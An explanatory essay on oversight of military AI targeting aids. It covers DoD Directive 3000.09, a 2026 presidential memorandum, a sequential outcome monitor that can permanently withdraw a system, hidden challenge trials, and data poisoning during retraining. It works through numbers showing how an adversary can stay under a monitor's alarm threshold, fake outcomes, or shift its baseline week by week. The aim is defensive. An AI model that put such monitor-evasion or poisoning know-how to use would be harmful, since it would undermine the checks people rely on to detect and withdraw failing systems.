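The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires tests to give sufficient confidence that a weapon system will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes failures caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a weapon that attacks a decoy may have failed even if its software ran as designed.

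The strictest rules apply to autonomous weapons that need senior approval. Before such a weapon enters service, three senior officials must verify that monitoring is in place to identify changes in the weapon's environment, data inputs and use. If the enemy's expected countermeasures later differ substantially from those the officials considered, the weapon needs a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive itself sets no sample size or minimum detection rate.

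The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover most decision aids. This boundary can look arbitrary. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that use autonomy to point out or rank potential targets for an operator, so the same ranking software could apparently be covered as part of a weapon but not on a planner's screen.

This may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one since. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new version should cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves.

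The memorandum applies to national-security AI in general, so it covers decision aids that the directive leaves out. It requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It also orders standard test methods and a plan that should include an AI test range.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale, as Singh notes, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

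### Monitoring with the power to withdraw

Testing that ends before a system is fielded cannot limit the harm from an opponent who waits for the testing to end. Singh proves that continued monitoring can limit this harm if the monitor can permanently withdraw the system.

This monitor works on outcomes, for example whether each strike hit a real launcher or a decoy. The builder sets three numbers in advance:

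- *p*₀, the highest failure rate to expect when nobody is attacking
- *H*, the number of uses to cover
- *α*, the acceptable chance of withdrawing the system by mistake at any point during those uses.

The monitor then keeps a score, starting at 1, for a possible higher failure rate *r*. Each failure multiplies the score by *r*/*p*₀, and each success multiplies it by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*₀). With *p*₀ at 22.5% and *r* at 50%, a failure multiplies the score by about 2.2 and a success by about 0.65. A high score means that *r* fits the record much better than *p*₀ does. The monitor keeps *H* such scores, for rates spread evenly between *p*₀ and 100%, and withdraws the system when their average reaches 1/*α*, which is 20 for a 5% chance of a mistaken withdrawal.

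Averaging over many failure rates matters because the enemy chooses how hard to attack. If the monitor tested only for a failure rate of 88%, its score would tend to fall whenever the actual rate was below about 58%. An enemy who held the rate at 50% would have a good chance of never triggering a withdrawal.

For at least eight uses, Singh proves that the number of failures above the expected *p*₀ per use is never more than

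√(½*H* × (ln(*H*/*α*) + (1 − *p*₀)/(4*p*₀))) + 1.

For 100 uses, with *p*₀ at 22.5% and *α* at 5%, the logarithm is 7.60 and the next term is 0.86. Their sum multiplied by 50 is 423. Adding 1 to the square root of 423, which is 20.57, gives a limit of 21.57 excess failures. With the 22.5 failures the builder already accepted, the system could fail about 44 times in 100 uses. This limit holds even if the enemy can see the score and adapts after every use.

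| Uses | Limit on excess failures | As a share of uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 74 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 257 | 2.6% |

The limit grows roughly as the square root of the number of uses, so it is weak at first and becomes much more useful over a long campaign. It is also a worst case, and Singh calculates that the best strategy against the monitor would produce an average of about 14 excess failures in 100 uses.

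The guarantee has conditions that are hard to meet in war. The failure rate without an attack must stay at or below *p*₀, or bad weather alone could cause a withdrawal. Setting *p*₀ high to avoid this means the enemy can cause some extra failures without triggering a withdrawal. If the rate without an attack is 10% and the builder sets *p*₀ at 22.5%, the enemy may be able to add 12.5 failures per 100 uses, and the total grows in proportion to the number of uses.

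Withdrawal must also be permanent, because if commanders restart the aid and its score after each alarm, the enemy gets a new allowance of failures each time. But a commander in the middle of a campaign may have nothing to replace the aid with, and the enemy may want it withdrawn. The guarantee limits failures but doesn't cover how long the aid stays in service, and it counts all failures equally, however serious.

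Above all, the monitor needs a true record of what happened after each use.

### Finding out what was really there

The enemy usually controls the ground where a strike lands and can remove or fake the wreckage. NATO could not rule this out in Kosovo. When commanders reject a nominated target, there is no strike and often no outcome to observe. An analyst's second look at the original image adds little independent evidence.

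False outcomes can keep a monitor from detecting an attack. If 60% of nominations are decoys and the enemy can fool the inspectors with half of those decoys, the launcher monitor's chance of raising an alarm on a batch of ten nominations falls from 94.5% to 35%.

An army can get more reliable outcomes by planting known objects. Its troops set out real launchers and decoys on ground they control, photograph them with the usual drones and mix the pictures with ordinary nominations. The software must keep a separate list of the planted objects so that nobody can approve a strike on one. At 20 planted decoys a day, the army would have 300 trials in 15 days. If the monitor caught 80% of the decoys, it would raise 16 more alarms a day. The five reviewers in the earlier example would then have 81 alarms a day instead of 65, and they can handle only 80.

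Singh analyses a similar scheme of hidden challenge trials and notes that the choice of trials must be secret. If the enemy can work out the random numbers used to choose them, it can behave well whenever someone is checking. The results also apply only to the kind of challenge used. Tests with planted dummies measure how well the monitor detects dummies its own side can build, which may be less convincing than the enemy's.

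Recovered wreckage, such as from the drones Ukraine shoots down, shows what the enemy is using now. The sample is too incomplete to give an overall detection rate by itself, but it can reveal a new type of decoy in time for the next red-team test.

Ground checks provide the most convincing evidence but are usually the slowest. Troops may reach a strike site only weeks later, if at all, and commanders who order 20 strikes a day will order 200 more during a ten-day wait. Singh's limit does not cover those strikes, because it holds only if each outcome is known before the next use.

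The limit is also weaker when inspectors check only some of the strikes. Suppose they visit a random five of each day's 20 strike sites and *p*₀ is 5%. For 100 inspections, the limit is about 26 excess decoys. Those inspections sample 400 strikes, so the total across all 400 could be around 100. An army might therefore use quick but doubtful outcomes to decide when to investigate further, and withdraw the aid permanently only on outcomes it has confirmed on the ground.

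### Retraining on contested data

Any monitor that stays in service needs updating, because seasons, cameras and vehicles change. The obvious method is to retrain it on recent field data. But the enemy supplies some of that data and can use it to shift the monitor's baseline for what counts as normal, which security researchers call poisoning.

Suppose a monitor's training data has an average brightness of 100, and the monitor raises an alarm on any launcher image at least 20 points brighter than that average. The enemy controls every launcher image from one area. Each week he makes them 19 points brighter than the monitor's current average, and each weekend the builder retrains the monitor. The table shows how bright his images can become without an alarm under three policies.

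| Week | Retrained only on last week's images | Half of training images fixed | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 119 | 119 |
| 2 | 138 | 129 | 119 |
| 3 | 157 | 133 | 119 |
| 4 | 176 | 136 | 119 |
| Long run | no limit | 138 | 119 |

With full retraining, the enemy can eventually make any image look normal. If half the training data is always a fixed set of trusted images with an average of 100, the monitor's average can never rise above 119. The fixed set limits how far the enemy can shift the monitor, but it also makes the monitor less able to adjust to genuine changes in conditions. A monitor that is never updated is the hardest to poison, but it may raise an alarm on every image after the first snowfall.

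The enemy can also poison a monitor through its false alarms. If tired reviewers mark all 200 painted trucks from the earlier example as harmless and the builder adds them to the normal data, the next version of the monitor may ignore the pattern even on a real launcher.

A frozen reference set helps catch both tricks. It contains images of real and false targets whose identity somebody has confirmed, and the enemy must not be able to change it. Before a new version of the monitor goes into use, evaluators run it and the old version on the set. If the new version misses decoys that the old one caught, they reject the update until they know why. They should add new examples only after confirming what the images show, and withhold some examples from the developers so that nobody can tune the monitor to pass.

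Vetting the data for each update matters as much as testing the updated monitor, because a reference set contains only known tricks. The builder should record where every new image came from and who confirmed its label. If an image entered the normal data only because the old monitor raised no alarm, nobody has independently confirmed that it is normal. The builder can also run the new version alongside the old one for a week and have people examine the cases where the two versions' outputs differ.

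If an update turns out to be poisoned, the builder needs to roll the monitor back to an earlier version, but the previous week's version may be poisoned too. If the enemy began brightening his images in week one and somebody noticed in week four, only a version from before week one is safe. The builder must therefore keep old versions and the data behind each.

These checks take time, and commanders facing a new decoy will want a new monitor quickly. Directive 3000.09 requires both tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data" and appropriate testing of changes after the initial operational tests. A builder can prepare by having the reference set, the red team and the previous version ready before the first new decoy appears.
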